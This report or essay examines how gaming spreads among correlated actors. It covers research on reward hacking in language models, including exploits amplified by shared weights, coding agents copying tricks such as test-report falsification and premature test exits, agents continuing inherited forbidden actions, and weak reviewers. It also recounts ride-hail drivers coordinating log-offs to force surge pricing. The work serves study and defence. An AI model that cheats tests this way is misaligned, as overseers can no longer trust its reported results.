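If 1,000 actors each have a 5% chance of gaming in a given hour, an average of 50 will do so, whether they are drivers who decide independently or copies that all do the same thing. For the drivers, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, and the number gaming is almost always between 30 and 70. For the copies, the number is zero in 95% of hours and 1,000 in the remaining 5%, and the standard deviation is about 218.

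For the cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between any two actors. With N actors who each have probability p,

standard deviation = √(N × p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, average of 50 | 7 | 23 | 69 | 154 | 218 |

A correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice by watching two actors, already triples the spread.

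The behavior of copies with identical weights is not always highly correlated, because it also depends on their circumstances. Suppose a policy exploits every faulty test it meets, and 5% of tests are faulty. If 1,000 copies work on 1,000 unrelated tasks, about 50 of them will use the exploit, with a standard deviation of 7, as for independent drivers. If they all work on the same task, either all of them will use it or none will.

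Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older model by Eckhardt and Lee to an AI that writes software and an AI that checks it, whose mistakes may coincide. The same reasoning gives the correlation among copies that face the same situation. If the policy uses the exploit with probability p(x) in situation x, and p̄ is the average over situations, then

ρ = variance of p(x) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

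If a policy uses the exploit 10% of the time on half of all tasks and never on the rest, its average rate is 5% and the correlation between copies on the same task is about 0.05. When 1,000 copies work on one task, the number that use the exploit has a standard deviation of about 50. The correlation reaches 1 only if the policy always uses the exploit on some tasks and never on the others.

Experiments on other kinds of choice suggest that real copies lie between the extremes. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, two different models 37%, and two people 14%. The figure for copies ranged from 27% to 92% across models. A policy that concentrates on one answer has values of p(x)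 close to 0 or 1, which is the condition for a high correlation.

Evidence from longer texts is less certain. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported that nearly all the metaphors formed two clusters, around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) did not find these two clusters. It also showed that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas exceed the original paper's similarity threshold just because they respond to the same prompt.

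Comparing models with people who answered the same prompts avoids much of this problem. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from people, where 1 is the maximum. The city and colour experiment doesn't have this problem because it counted exact matches. But none of these studies measured exploits, and a model that nearly always names the same city may still cheat on a test in some runs and not in others.

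### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The usual worry is that the decision-makers will all fail together when conditions change. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even when conditions don't change and the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

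In an invented example, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. A human recruiter ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, and second or third 20% of the time each. An algorithm ranks the good applicant first 70% of the time, and second or third 15% each. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two, so they miss the good applicant the 15% of the time that it ranks that person last. If each has its own recruiter, the first firm misses the good applicant 40% of the time, and when it does, the second misses 30% of the time, so both miss only 12% of the time. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it.

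The harm comes from losing an independent second opinion. Similarly, a company may run a hard task on many copies in the hope that one will find an honest solution. If the policy strongly favours the exploit, the extra attempts mostly repeat it.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later generalized the hiring model and proved that the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as what firms reach by choosing for themselves. The proof assumes that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than wrongly. If there is no limit on how far advice can violate this condition, the loss can also be unlimited. An exploit violates the condition because the verifier consistently ranks a wrong answer above an honest attempt, so the bound does not apply.

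In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss gaming by job applicants. If every firm uses the same scoring algorithm, a trick that works at one firm works at all of them. If firms use different algorithms, genuine improvement raises an applicant's score everywhere, while a trick raises it at only one firm. Even then, an applicant may do best to pick one firm and game its algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging the scores of several algorithms, which makes a trick against any one of them less valuable. They also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because its effects trace back to one ranking.

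In this theory, the shared algorithm does the evaluating, whereas copies with an exploit are being evaluated. AI training can have a monoculture on both sides, with one policy attempting thousands of tasks and one verifier scoring them. Averaging the scores of several verifiers would address only the monoculture in verification.

### Exploits that need simultaneous action

Copies need no trust or recruitment to share an exploit, but a tactic like the joint log-off works only if enough participants use it at once. If copies of a model drove taxis, having the idea in their weights would not be enough to make them log off at the same time.

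Correlated behavior can partly replace an agreement. In the simulated day with 160 drivers, more than 40 of the 100 idle drivers had to log off before the fare rose. If each driver independently has a 30% chance of logging off, more than 40 do so only about 1% of the time. If they all make the same choice, with the same 30% chance, this happens 30% of the time, even without communication. Copies would do this only if they reacted in the same way to something they all observed at once, such as a landing time.

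Ballestero and colleagues tested how well copies of a model coordinate without communicating. When matching answers earned a reward, copies matched 72% of the time and people 31%. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. When different answers earned a reward, copies did much worse than people, matching 27% of the time compared with 4%.

Some collective tactics need the participants to do different things. When riders were price-sensitive and nearly as numerous as drivers, a driver's best response to another driver logging off was to stay online. Two drivers can agree to take turns, but two AI copies that always respond the same way to the same input would both log off or both stay online unless something in their inputs distinguished them.

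## Experiments on shared weights and on agents that copy each other

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen tested how training with shared weights affects a wrong answer that a faulty verifier accepts on some tasks and rejects on others. Their model was small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer after each update, so most of their results don't depend on which answers came up in a sample of runs.

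### Sixty-four multiplication problems

The tasks were the 64 multiplications of two numbers from 2 to 9. The model had to reply with two digits, from 00 to 99. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers chose the wrong answers from numbers, such as 97, that are not the answer to any of the 64 problems.

They then varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. With fully local exploits, each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, while with a universal exploit, one wrong answer earned reward on all 64 problems. The verifier made 64 mistakes in either case, so an auditor who only counted mistakes would have seen no difference.

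Before reinforcement learning, the model's average success rate was 44%, but it solved some problems most of the time and others almost never. Its earlier training had also included a few demonstrations of wrong answers that earn reward. As a result, an average of 12.8% of the rewarded answers to each problem were wrong. This share would stay the same if reinforcement learning increased the probability of all rewarded answers by the same factor.

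After 400 updates, the share of rewarded errors was 0.025 with local exploits, which each worked on only one problem, and 0.160 with a universal exploit. The model's true accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%, respectively. Training with shared weights therefore removed about four fifths of the rewarded errors in the local case. The evidence that it amplified the universal exploit is weaker at this setting, because ten repetitions from different random starting points ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and the median, 0.11, was below the starting share.

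The amplification is much clearer when each update changes the weights more. For their main results, the researchers used the smallest step size that achieved nearly the best score from the verifier, which an engineer could choose without knowing the true accuracy. Other step sizes changed the share of rewarded errors as follows:

| Step size, relative to the main setting | Change with local exploits | Change with a universal exploit |
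|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 3 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 10 | +0.21 | +0.87 |

The universal exploit ended up more common than the local ones at every step size, but whether either rose above its starting level depended on the step size. With the largest steps in the table, even local exploits spread, and true accuracy in the local case fell to 27.5%. The researchers also trained the model with the group method that DeepSeek used for R1, drawing eight answers per problem. Local exploits again became rarer and universal ones much more common. Training amplified a wrong answer if the verifier accepted it on more than about 27% of problems.

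### How one problem changes the answers to another

With shared weights, training on one problem also changes the answers to the others. Take a wrong answer h. The effect of problem x′ on the probability of h at problem x is proportional to

κ × π(h | x′) × (r − V).

Here κ measures how much a weight change that makes h more probable at x′ also raises its probability at x, and π(h | x′) is how often the model answers h at x′. The reward r is 1 if the verifier accepts h at x′ and 0 if not, and V is the model's average reward at x′. Problems where the verifier accepts h raise the probability of h in proportion to 1 − V, and problems where the verifier rejects h lower it in proportion to V.

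Suppose the model earns reward half the time on every problem, and κ and π(h | x′) are the same everywhere. If 16 of the 64 problems accept h, they contribute 16 × 0.5 = 8 units upward and the other 48 contribute 24 units downward, so training suppresses the exploit. If 48 problems accept it, the contributions are 24 units upward and 8 downward, so training amplifies it.

Once the model has improved enough to earn reward 90% of the time, the 48 accepting problems push the exploit up by only 4.8 units, while the 16 rejecting ones push it down by 14.4. The exploit therefore shrinks, though it grew early in training. In this simple case, an exploit grows when the share of problems that accept it is larger than the model's current success rate with the verifier. No problem rejects a universal exploit, so nothing pushes it down in this way.

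Real models make a given mistake more often on some problems than on others, and the researchers showed that this affects how training changes the mistake's frequency. In one experiment, they started from a model that gave the same wrong answer about equally often on all 64 problems, and varied only the problems on which the verifier accepted it. At the main step size, training suppressed this answer even when the verifier accepted it on half of the problems. In the original experiment, by contrast, the model had learned to give each wrong answer mainly where the verifier accepted it. A local exploit had a probability of about 3.3% on its own problem and 0.5% on the others, so there was less of it to suppress on the problems where the verifier rejected it.

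Predicting an exploit's growth therefore requires knowing both its reach across tasks and how much of the model's tendency to make the mistake falls on tasks where the verifier makes the corresponding mistake. Even then, the prediction is rough, because the formula covers only the effect of the same wrong answer on both problems, and other effects of sharing are about as large. The formula predicted the right direction for 93% of averages over groups of problems but only 70% of individual problems.

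### Removing the sharing

To check that shared weights caused the difference, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own model. All 64 models started with identical weights, but each trained on only one problem, so an update for one problem could not affect another.

Each doubling of the number of problems with the same exploit raised the share of rewarded errors by about 0.021 in the shared model and by 0.002 in the separate models, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a universal exploit, the separate models reduced the share by 0.09 and reached an accuracy of 95.9%.

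Sharing weights helped, however, when each exploit worked on only one task. The typical odds of giving the accepted wrong answer rather than the right one ended up about 2.7 times lower in the shared model than in the separate ones. With an exploit that worked on every task, they ended up about eight times higher. For the same reason, copies of a commercial model could be less prone than a collection of specialized models to exploits that work on a single task, and more prone to ones that work everywhere.

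### Which faults to fix first

The difference matters in practice for companies that repair their verifiers. Li, Pandey and Chen prepared a model with one universal exploit and one local exploit per problem, then compared a patch that removed the universal exploit with one that removed all 64 local ones. Each patch eliminated 64 mistakes, so by that count they looked equally valuable.

After training at the main step size, the model's true accuracy was 98.7% when the universal exploit had been patched and 90.9% when the local exploits had been patched instead, a gap of 8 points. With steps three times as large, the gap was 38 points. The verifier gave the model a score of at least 97% in every case, so an engineer watching that score would not have been able to tell which patch had worked.

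Shared weights explain most of the gap at the larger step size but little of it at the main one. Models with separate parameters for each problem also showed a gap of 6 points, because the universal exploit and the local ones were not equally common at the start. Subtracting those 6 points leaves a gap of about 2 points at the main step size, which could be chance, and 32 at the larger one.

A common safeguard penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting behavior. In this experiment, a strong penalty also prevented training from suppressing local exploits, whose share stayed at its starting level. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

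A verifier's overall error rate poorly predicts such effects. The researchers varied both the reach of the exploits and the number of wrong answers accepted per problem over an eightfold range. Reach accounted for 43% of the variation in how training shifted the odds, and the number of wrong answers accounted for 12%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result from another simple task with deliberately planted verifier errors. Learning slowed, stopped early or collapsed depending on the pattern of the errors, and the error rate did not predict which.

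It is uncertain how far these results apply to large models. The transformer had 101,706 weights, about one ten-millionth as many as Kimi K2. The exploits were planted, and each used the same two-digit answer across tasks, whereas a trick for passing programming tests may need different code for every task. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that an exploit's reach could explain why earlier studies of language models disagree. One study, in which each task had its own faulty tests, found no growth in exploits during training, while another, of an exploit that worked on every task, found that training amplified it. They did not test this explanation on either study's models.

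### Exploits that spread through code

A model can also pick up an exploit from text written by another model, even if its own training never rewarded that exploit. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using agents, which are models that carry out tasks by writing files and running programs.

The researchers first made two source models that used exploits. They trained small open-weight models on about 47,000 artificial documents that described how coding tests work and how a program can cheat them, and that called such cheating misaligned. The models then went through ordinary instruction training, followed by 500 steps of reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems with a verifier that could be cheated. One source, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly learned to add a file that falsifies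 the test report. The other, based on Gemma 3 12B, mostly learned to end the test before it can register a failure.

The targets were 14 models that had not gone through this training. Each target saw three, five or ten solutions by a source model and then wrote its own solution to a different problem. Its instructions described the examples as solutions from the team's shared library that had passed the automated tests, and didn't mention cheating. The researchers counted an exploit only if the code contained a known trick, passed the faulty verifier and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 of these cases by hand and found no false alarms.

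The effect varied widely between targets. After ten examples from the Qwen source, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 85% of its solutions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. More examples usually had more effect, and Opus 4.7's rate rose from 52% with three examples to 74% with five. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to pick up the trick of ending the test early, and used an exploit in only 19% of solutions after ten examples from the Gemma source. Hu and colleagues think this is because the extra file looks like normal testing equipment, while an abrupt stop has no obvious connection with the task.

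Some of the smaller models may have rarely used the trick because they failed to recognize or reproduce it. That is unlikely to explain low adoption by GPT-5.5, a strong programmer, which may have been unwilling to use it. Adoption also depended on the source's training. When a source had only read the documents, or had only gone through reinforcement learning, at most about 2% of any target's solutions contained an exploit.

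### Shared memory, plans and failed attempts

Code examples were only one of the channels. In the shared-memory experiment, a source and a target solved the same new problem separately in each of 12 rounds. Their solutions and test results went into a common record, which the target could read in later rounds. In another experiment, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language and the target turned it into code. The source had trained only as a programmer, but about 72% of the Qwen source's plans told the target to cheat. The table shows how often targets used an exploit when they worked with this source:

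| Target model | Ten code examples | Shared memory | Plan, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

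A model's susceptibility depended on whether it was shown examples of cheating or given a plan to cheat. Opus 4.7 copied examples far more often than it followed plans, while Llama 3.3 never copied the Qwen source's examples but followed plans more often than any other target model. When the planner could revise its plan after each failure, Llama's rate rose to 41%. With a planner that had not learned to cheat, no target model used an exploit on more than 1% of problems.

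Failure also made some models more likely to cheat. In a further test, targets that failed received the error report and could retry up to eight times. GPT-5.5 then used an exploit on between 4% and 30% of the problems it had initially failed, depending on the source and the number of examples. Testing only first attempts would have made it look practically immune.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish between originating an unsafe strategy and adopting one. They gave agents 20 tasks in which some actions were forbidden. Agents that started from scratch took a forbidden action in 0% to 5% of cases. Agents that inherited another model's unsafe work in progress and were told to continue it did so in 40% to 95% of cases, a rate 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the harmful action directly.

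This test presents the unsafe work as the agent's own unfinished task, which is probably more persuasive than an example from a teammate. A modified model produced the unsafe work on purpose, so the figures measure how agents respond to exposure, not how often it would occur. For exposure to occur, agents also need a way to pass information to each other. Wu and colleagues found that, under the default settings of one public testing system, runs that were meant to be separate could share data. Turning off the network connection prevented this.

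### When an exploit outlives its source

Once a target has used an exploit, its code can become an example for the next agent. Hu and colleagues arranged targets in chains of six, all based on the same model. The first agent saw the source's solutions, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's solutions that had passed the faulty verifier.

On the full set of problems, exploits generally became rarer along the chain because honest solutions also passed and made up more of the examples. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with problems that the model solved honestly in at most half of its attempts, and exploits persisted in several chains. With the Qwen source, they remained common among agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro that began with the Gemma source, they became much more common after the source left.

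The exploit also changed along these chains. The Gemma source usually submitted a bare command that stopped the test. Later agents placed the command inside normal-looking code and added comments explaining why it was supposedly needed. With each successive agent, a larger share of exploits included such a justification, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the justifications as more persuasive. After ten examples from the sixth agent, Qwen3-235B used an exploit in 87% of its solutions, compared with 16% after ten examples from the Gemma source. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 83% and 15%.

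The surrounding code had changed too, so the justifications are not the only possible reason. But Hu and colleagues also compared exploits with and without a justification when they estimated how fast an exploit spreads.

### The propagation factor

Their measure resembles the reproduction number of an infectious disease. Suppose that each agent sees k examples, and let x be the share of circulating solutions that contain the exploit. While x is small, an agent sees one such solution with a probability of about kx. It then produces an exploit of its own with probability θ. Let u be the probability that an agent which has seen only honest examples passes the verifier without an exploit. The share in the next set of solutions is then approximately

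next share = R × x, where R = k × θ / u.

A rare exploit becomes more common if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. In an invented example, each agent sees five solutions from a pool in which 2% contain an exploit, and an agent that sees an exploit copies it 12% of the time. About 10% of agents see one, so about 1.2% of attempts reproduce it. If honest attempts pass 20% of the time, exploits make up about 6% of the next round's passing solutions, three times the original share, so R is 3. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, exploits make up only about 1.5%, and R is 0.75. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but the second has more honest solutions to copy.

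For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the exploit came with a justification, and below 1 when it didn't. For the same model on the full set of problems, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets, R was below 1 with or without a justification. Exploits died out in those chains, but grew in the hard-problem chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro once justifications had become common.

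They then tested the role of honest solutions directly by adding some to the pool from which agents drew their examples. According to the formula, exploits should stop growing when the added solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Exploits grew with no added solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains were free of exploits by the third agent.

The formula applies only while exploits are rare, and it assumes that an agent's response depends on how many exploits it sees, not how they are written. The growing justifications break this assumption, which is why the estimates differ so much. An exploit with an R below 1 can also spread if it starts out common, because several examples may be more convincing than one. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found this kind of response for beliefs.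 Agents' adoption of a claim followed an S-shaped curve, and also depended on the claim's plausibility, its source's reliability, and the agent's assigned persona and earlier beliefs. Giving an agent a simple prior belief could make it accept social information readily or never accept it.

### What review does

A reviewer who checks solutions before other agents see them changes R by the ratio of two acceptance rates:

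R with review = R × (share of exploits accepted / share of honest solutions accepted).

To bring an R of 3.4 below 1, a reviewer has to accept exploits less than 29% as often as honest solutions. A reviewer that accepts 20% of exploits and 90% of honest solutions reduces R to about 0.76. But one that accepts half of each leaves R at 3.4, because it removes the same proportion of honest solutions as of exploits.

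Hu and colleagues tested review with plans written by the Qwen source, but not in the chains, so its effect on R is calculated rather than measured. They first asked each target to inspect its own code before submitting it, which reduced exploits for every model, though most still produced some. Separate models acting as reviewers did better. All of them reduced the number of exploits that got through, some to zero or nearly zero, but even the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more exploits through if they knew the code had passed the automated tests.

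Test results also misled several coordinating models, which assigned problems to four agents based on their records. These coordinators chose a source model trained in exploits more often than a version of it without that training. They could favor the source without copying the exploit themselves, because its success rate looked good. If agents share their solutions, each extra problem assigned to the source gives the others more exploits to read.

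By contrast, a model that combined four agents' solutions almost always dropped the exploit if an honest agent had also passed the tests. If no honest agent had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the Gemma source's exploit 43% of the time. In the chains, too, the exploit was most likely to persist when honest work was failing.

### Experiments with people

Like a target that reads a teammate's code, a driver who hears of a tactic may not adopt it. He must first believe that it works and be willing to try it, and the simple model of word of mouth leaves out this step.

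There seems to be no controlled experiment in which gig workers teach each other to game a platform. Ashkrof, Correia and Cats (2022), in *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, surveyed 576 American drivers about where they would go in hypothetical situations and found that surge pricing strongly attracts them, but each driver answered alone. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) uses language models as drivers and varies what they know about the platform's rule, which would be a natural way to study shared tactics among gig workers.

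*I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, a laboratory study of dishonesty, offers some indirect evidence. People lied more in groups than alone, mainly because of what they said to each other. They exchanged more arguments for lying than for honesty, and the increase in lying did not depend on whether the others profited from a member's lie. These arguments are the nearest human parallel to the justifications in the Gemini chains, although the groups were discussing whether to lie and did not have to learn a technique.

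People also vary in their willingness to take part. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* describes pairs who could cheat together when reporting die rolls, with one person misreporting a number and the other matching it. Cheating was common only when both people had a weak tendency to follow rules, so one rule-follower in a pair was enough to reduce it.

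Exposure to dishonest people had a smaller effect in *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*. The 32 participants cheated in 55% of trials at the start, 70% in the part with a dishonest group and 60% in the part with an honest one. Since cheating also rose with the honest group, the dishonest group may account for only about 10 points of the 15-point increase.

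The best experiment on how workers share techniques concerns honest techniques. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues randomly paired more than 650 salespeople at an American company that sells television, phone and internet packages by telephone. For four weeks, some pairs met to discuss difficult calls using a worksheet, some could win prizes for raising their joint sales, and some did both. A control group did neither. According to the published version, salespeople who had the meetings increased their sales by more than 15% on average, and the gains lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment. Prizes alone raised sales only while they were on offer.

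The gains were largest for people whose partner was a top seller, which suggests that they had learned something and were not just working harder. More than 70% of pairs who met wrote down specific advice, such as which products to sell together. Before the experiment, the salespeople knew who the best sellers were and expected them to help if asked. Many still did not ask, and one spoke of an "intimidation factor".

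AI agents with a shared memory don't face this obstacle, because the software shows them other agents' solutions. But the salespeople kept what they had learned after the meetings ended, whereas an agent in a chain could copy an exploit only if it appeared in the previous agent's examples.

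## How drivers find, teach and dispute tactics

Ride-hail drivers have to find each other first, unlike the workers in the sales experiment, whose company paired them and gave them a worksheet. Mareike Möhlmann, who studied Uber drivers in London and New York, writes in an article for Warwick Business School that they typically don't know other Uber drivers in their area and have no colleagues to compare notes with. Some drivers in her research nevertheless arranged to log off together.

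### From a guess to a shared trick

In *Hands on the Wheel* (2017), Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson used interviews and forum data to sort drivers' responses to Uber's software into guessing, resisting, switching and gaming. The data included 1,012 posts from the drivers' forum UberPeople, according to Warwick Business School. One forum member reported that he had ignored requests for UberPOOL, a shared-ride service drivers disliked, and that they stopped coming after two or three days. He supposed Uber meant this as a punishment, but anyone who read his post could try the same thing alone.

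*How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017) quotes the researchers as saying that other drivers often echoed such stories, "creating an urge to act". This repetition is weaker evidence than a test, because ten drivers who repeat a story may all be relying on a single observation.

Five Uber drivers in Berlin tested whether customer ratings determine who gets the best trips. They lined up four cars side by side, used their second phones to book rides as customers at the same moment, and compared the trips they were offered. The driver with the lowest rating got the best trip, and the group concluded that ratings mattered little. But if the software had assigned the trips at random, the lowest-rated of the four drivers would still have had a one-in-four chance of getting the best one. A single round could rule out a strict preference for high ratings, but it couldn't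 show much more about how ratings affect trips.

Teaching often happens in chat groups. *Algorithms of Resistance* (Bonini and Treré, 2024) describes Stefano, a 43-year-old photographer in Livorno, Italy, who began delivering for Deliveroo during the first COVID-19 lockdown. He earned almost €300 in his first week, but he later forgot to cancel a Saturday shift, and the app began to offer him only quiet hours. Other couriers in a local WhatsApp group explained that his reliability score had dropped from 100% to 98%, and a Sardinian member taught him how to cancel without losing points. Stefano said he would have quit without the group.

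Bonini and Treré met Stefano through a mutual friend, and he led them to other couriers in Livorno, who put them in touch with more in Florence, Naples and Milan. Some of these couriers kept audio diaries about their tactics over the summer of 2020. This method works well for tracing how a trick passes from one person to the next. It can't confirm the couriers' theories about the software, and a trick can work even if the explanation that comes with it is wrong. Bonini and Treré are careful to say that Stefano learned how the couriers of Livorno imagine the algorithm works.

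Members also adapt what they learn. Deliveroo's riders in Berlin had to log in for the shifts they had booked, and those with the best attendance got first choice of the next week's shifts. Riders discovered that logging in from home counted as attendance if their home was inside the delivery zone. One rider who was often across town gave his PIN to a friend in the right zone, who logged him in and out within the first 15 minutes. Deliveroo later changed its booking system in almost all its European cities, and the trick stopped working.

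In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman found that workers have the most freedom to resist before a task begins, when customers can hardly monitor them, and less at each later stage. Over three years, they conducted 189 interviews and took part as workers and as customers on two large platforms, one for rides and one for freelance projects. They also cite earlier reports of drivers who paid friends and family to request rides from them, which raised their acceptance rates, and of Amazon couriers who hung their phones in trees near distribution centres to seem closer to the next order. Drivers who log off together also act before a task begins, when no passenger is waiting for a particular driver.

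The best starting point for seeing the range of collective tactics is a catalogue of 30 cases by Sigg and her colleagues, who also modeled #DeclineNow. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Living artefact of collective action cases* explains that they searched forums, Facebook groups, Reddit threads, newspapers and the scientific literature, and grouped the cases by mechanism. The catalogue includes only cases that someone had written about, so it shows how varied the tactics are but gives little evidence of how common they are.

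### Organizing a shortage in Boston and Tampa

A courier can learn from a stranger how to cancel a shift, but a driver who joins a group log-off has to trust the others to stay offline. In an anonymous account from May 2014, a driver in Los Angeles described slowly befriending a group of Armenian Uber drivers, who made up most of the city's drivers at the time. One evening they invited him to help "fix the rates". As they stood in a parking lot, one of them announced that everybody should log off.

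The most detailed account of such an action comes from Boston. For *Making a digital working class*, Robinson (2017) spent a year there doing fieldwork, including ride-alongs with drivers, long interviews and participant observation. One chapter of the thesis describes what she calls a strike against the algorithm at Logan Airport in the spring of 2016. Drivers needed a licence to work at the airport, so the same people kept meeting in its parking lot and got to know each other. They belonged to several ethnic communities and drove for different Uber services. One organizer estimated that he reached 20 leaders of informal driver groups through meetings in the lot, Facebook groups, email and two WhatsApp groups.

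The drivers agreed to hold the surge at 1.5 times the normal fare for 12 hours. They hired someone to keep a list and make sure that only two drivers were online at any time. At first the fare rose as planned, but after a couple of hours the multiplier stopped climbing. The drivers checked Uber's customer app and saw several cars online at the airport. Some drivers might have broken the strike, but nobody could identify them, and the organizers suspected that Uber had put fake cars on the map. The drivers couldn't tell from their phones which explanation was right. After Uber emailed them threatening to deactivate their accounts, they sent a delegation to its office with a list of problems and suggestions.

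The list in Boston dealt with a weakness of the joint log-off. *Your Private Driver*, a sceptical commentary on the research by Möhlmann and her colleagues, argues that the surge vanishes when all the drivers come back at once. The list kept only two drivers online at a time, so there was no sudden return. But most of the drivers sat idle for most of the day, which is probably why they needed someone to enforce the order.

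Mrvos's *Illusioned and Alienated* describes how Uber drivers in Tampa, Florida, responded to a 30% fare cut in December 2015. They gathered in the airport car park, accepted requests and then didn't collect the passengers. They waited until 50 or 60 drivers were in the queue while the app showed only five or six. Once prices had risen, they began picking up passengers. Uber permanently deactivated the organizers the next day.

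Other drivers carried on differently. On Saturday nights they lined up downtown in ordinary traffic, accepted rides, kept their doors locked and didn't move, until Howard Avenue was jammed. There were also street protests. Two months later the higher rates were back, but the drivers' cooperation did not last.

Mrvos drove 103 trips for Uber in June 2018 and interviewed 20 drivers over the following winter, many of whom she found at the airport or through other drivers. Her account of the Tampa action relies on what one participant remembered about three years later, and on news articles and other online sources. It is good evidence that the action took place and of how the participant understood it, but weaker evidence that the action restored the old rates, since Uber changed its rates often and may have had other reasons for restoring them.

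### Reagan National Airport, 2019

The best-known case became public in May 2019, when the Washington television station WJLA reported it in *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*. Between 120 and 150 drivers filled the Uber and Lyft parking lot outside the airport and waited, sometimes for hours, for the evening rush. Several times a night, they all logged off for a minute or two.

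Drivers used the flight schedule to time their logoffs. One told the station that everyone knew when the planes landed and that they all logged off five minutes before. Few of the arriving passengers could have requested a car by then, so the drivers probably lost little work during a short absence. According to longer passages from the station's report, reproduced by the travel blog Live and Let's Fly, drivers stood at different corners of the lot and told the others to turn off their apps. One person watched the price, and when the surge reached its usual cutoff of about $13, everyone logged back on. Gizmodo's *Are Uber and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing* adds that this person followed the price on a different app and told the others when to return.

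Drivers said the surge added $10 or $12 to a fare, occasionally $19, and that everyone who logged back on received it. If so, the tactic works despite the objection that returning drivers end their own surge, because each driver locks in the higher fare on logging on, even if it disappears a moment later for anyone else. The tactic therefore depends on a detail of the pricing software that could differ between cities or change overnight.

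When asked whether everyone took part, one driver answered "100 percent". As a participant, he had reasons to say this, and he is unlikely to have checked 150 phones. But the lot made it easier to notice who was cooperating than it would have been among drivers scattered across a city. The station found no evidence of log-offs at the region's other two large airports, Dulles and Baltimore-Washington. *Can Uber drivers really manipulate surge pricing as reported in the media* (Avedian, 2019) suggests that this was partly because those airports had no central lot where drivers had to wait.

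Avedian, an Uber driver himself, doubted the story. He thought a log-off might work at an airport with a very small queue but would take a huge effort to coordinate, and that the drivers on television probably wanted attention. His doubt is reasonable for drivers in general but less persuasive for this lot, where drivers with the same complaint about pay waited within sight of each other every evening with nothing else to do.

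News of the tactic then spread beyond the parking lot. Salon's *Uber is upset that its underpaid drivers are gaming the app* recounts that a month later the station reported similar stories from drivers around the country. Other drivers were angry that the secret was out. On Reddit and YouTube, drivers joked about a "Surge Club" whose first rule was not to talk about it. One of them, whose channel had more than 20,000 subscribers, said that people had been doing it for a very long time, according to Hamilton's *Uber drivers are reportedly colluding to trigger 'surge' prices*. A viewer could learn the method from such a video in minutes, but would still need a lot full of drivers willing to use it.

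### The Indian action of 7 February 2026

Indian unions tried to organize drivers on a far larger scale, and in public. Before 7 February 2026, they called on drivers for Uber and its Indian rivals Ola and Rapido to join an "All India Breakdown". The Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union, in southern India, asked drivers to refuse bookings when demand peaked. Its president, Shaik Salauddin, said drivers could see demand online and declined bookings whenever it surged, according to Business Standard's *Ride hailing app services partially impacted as drivers go on strike* (2026).

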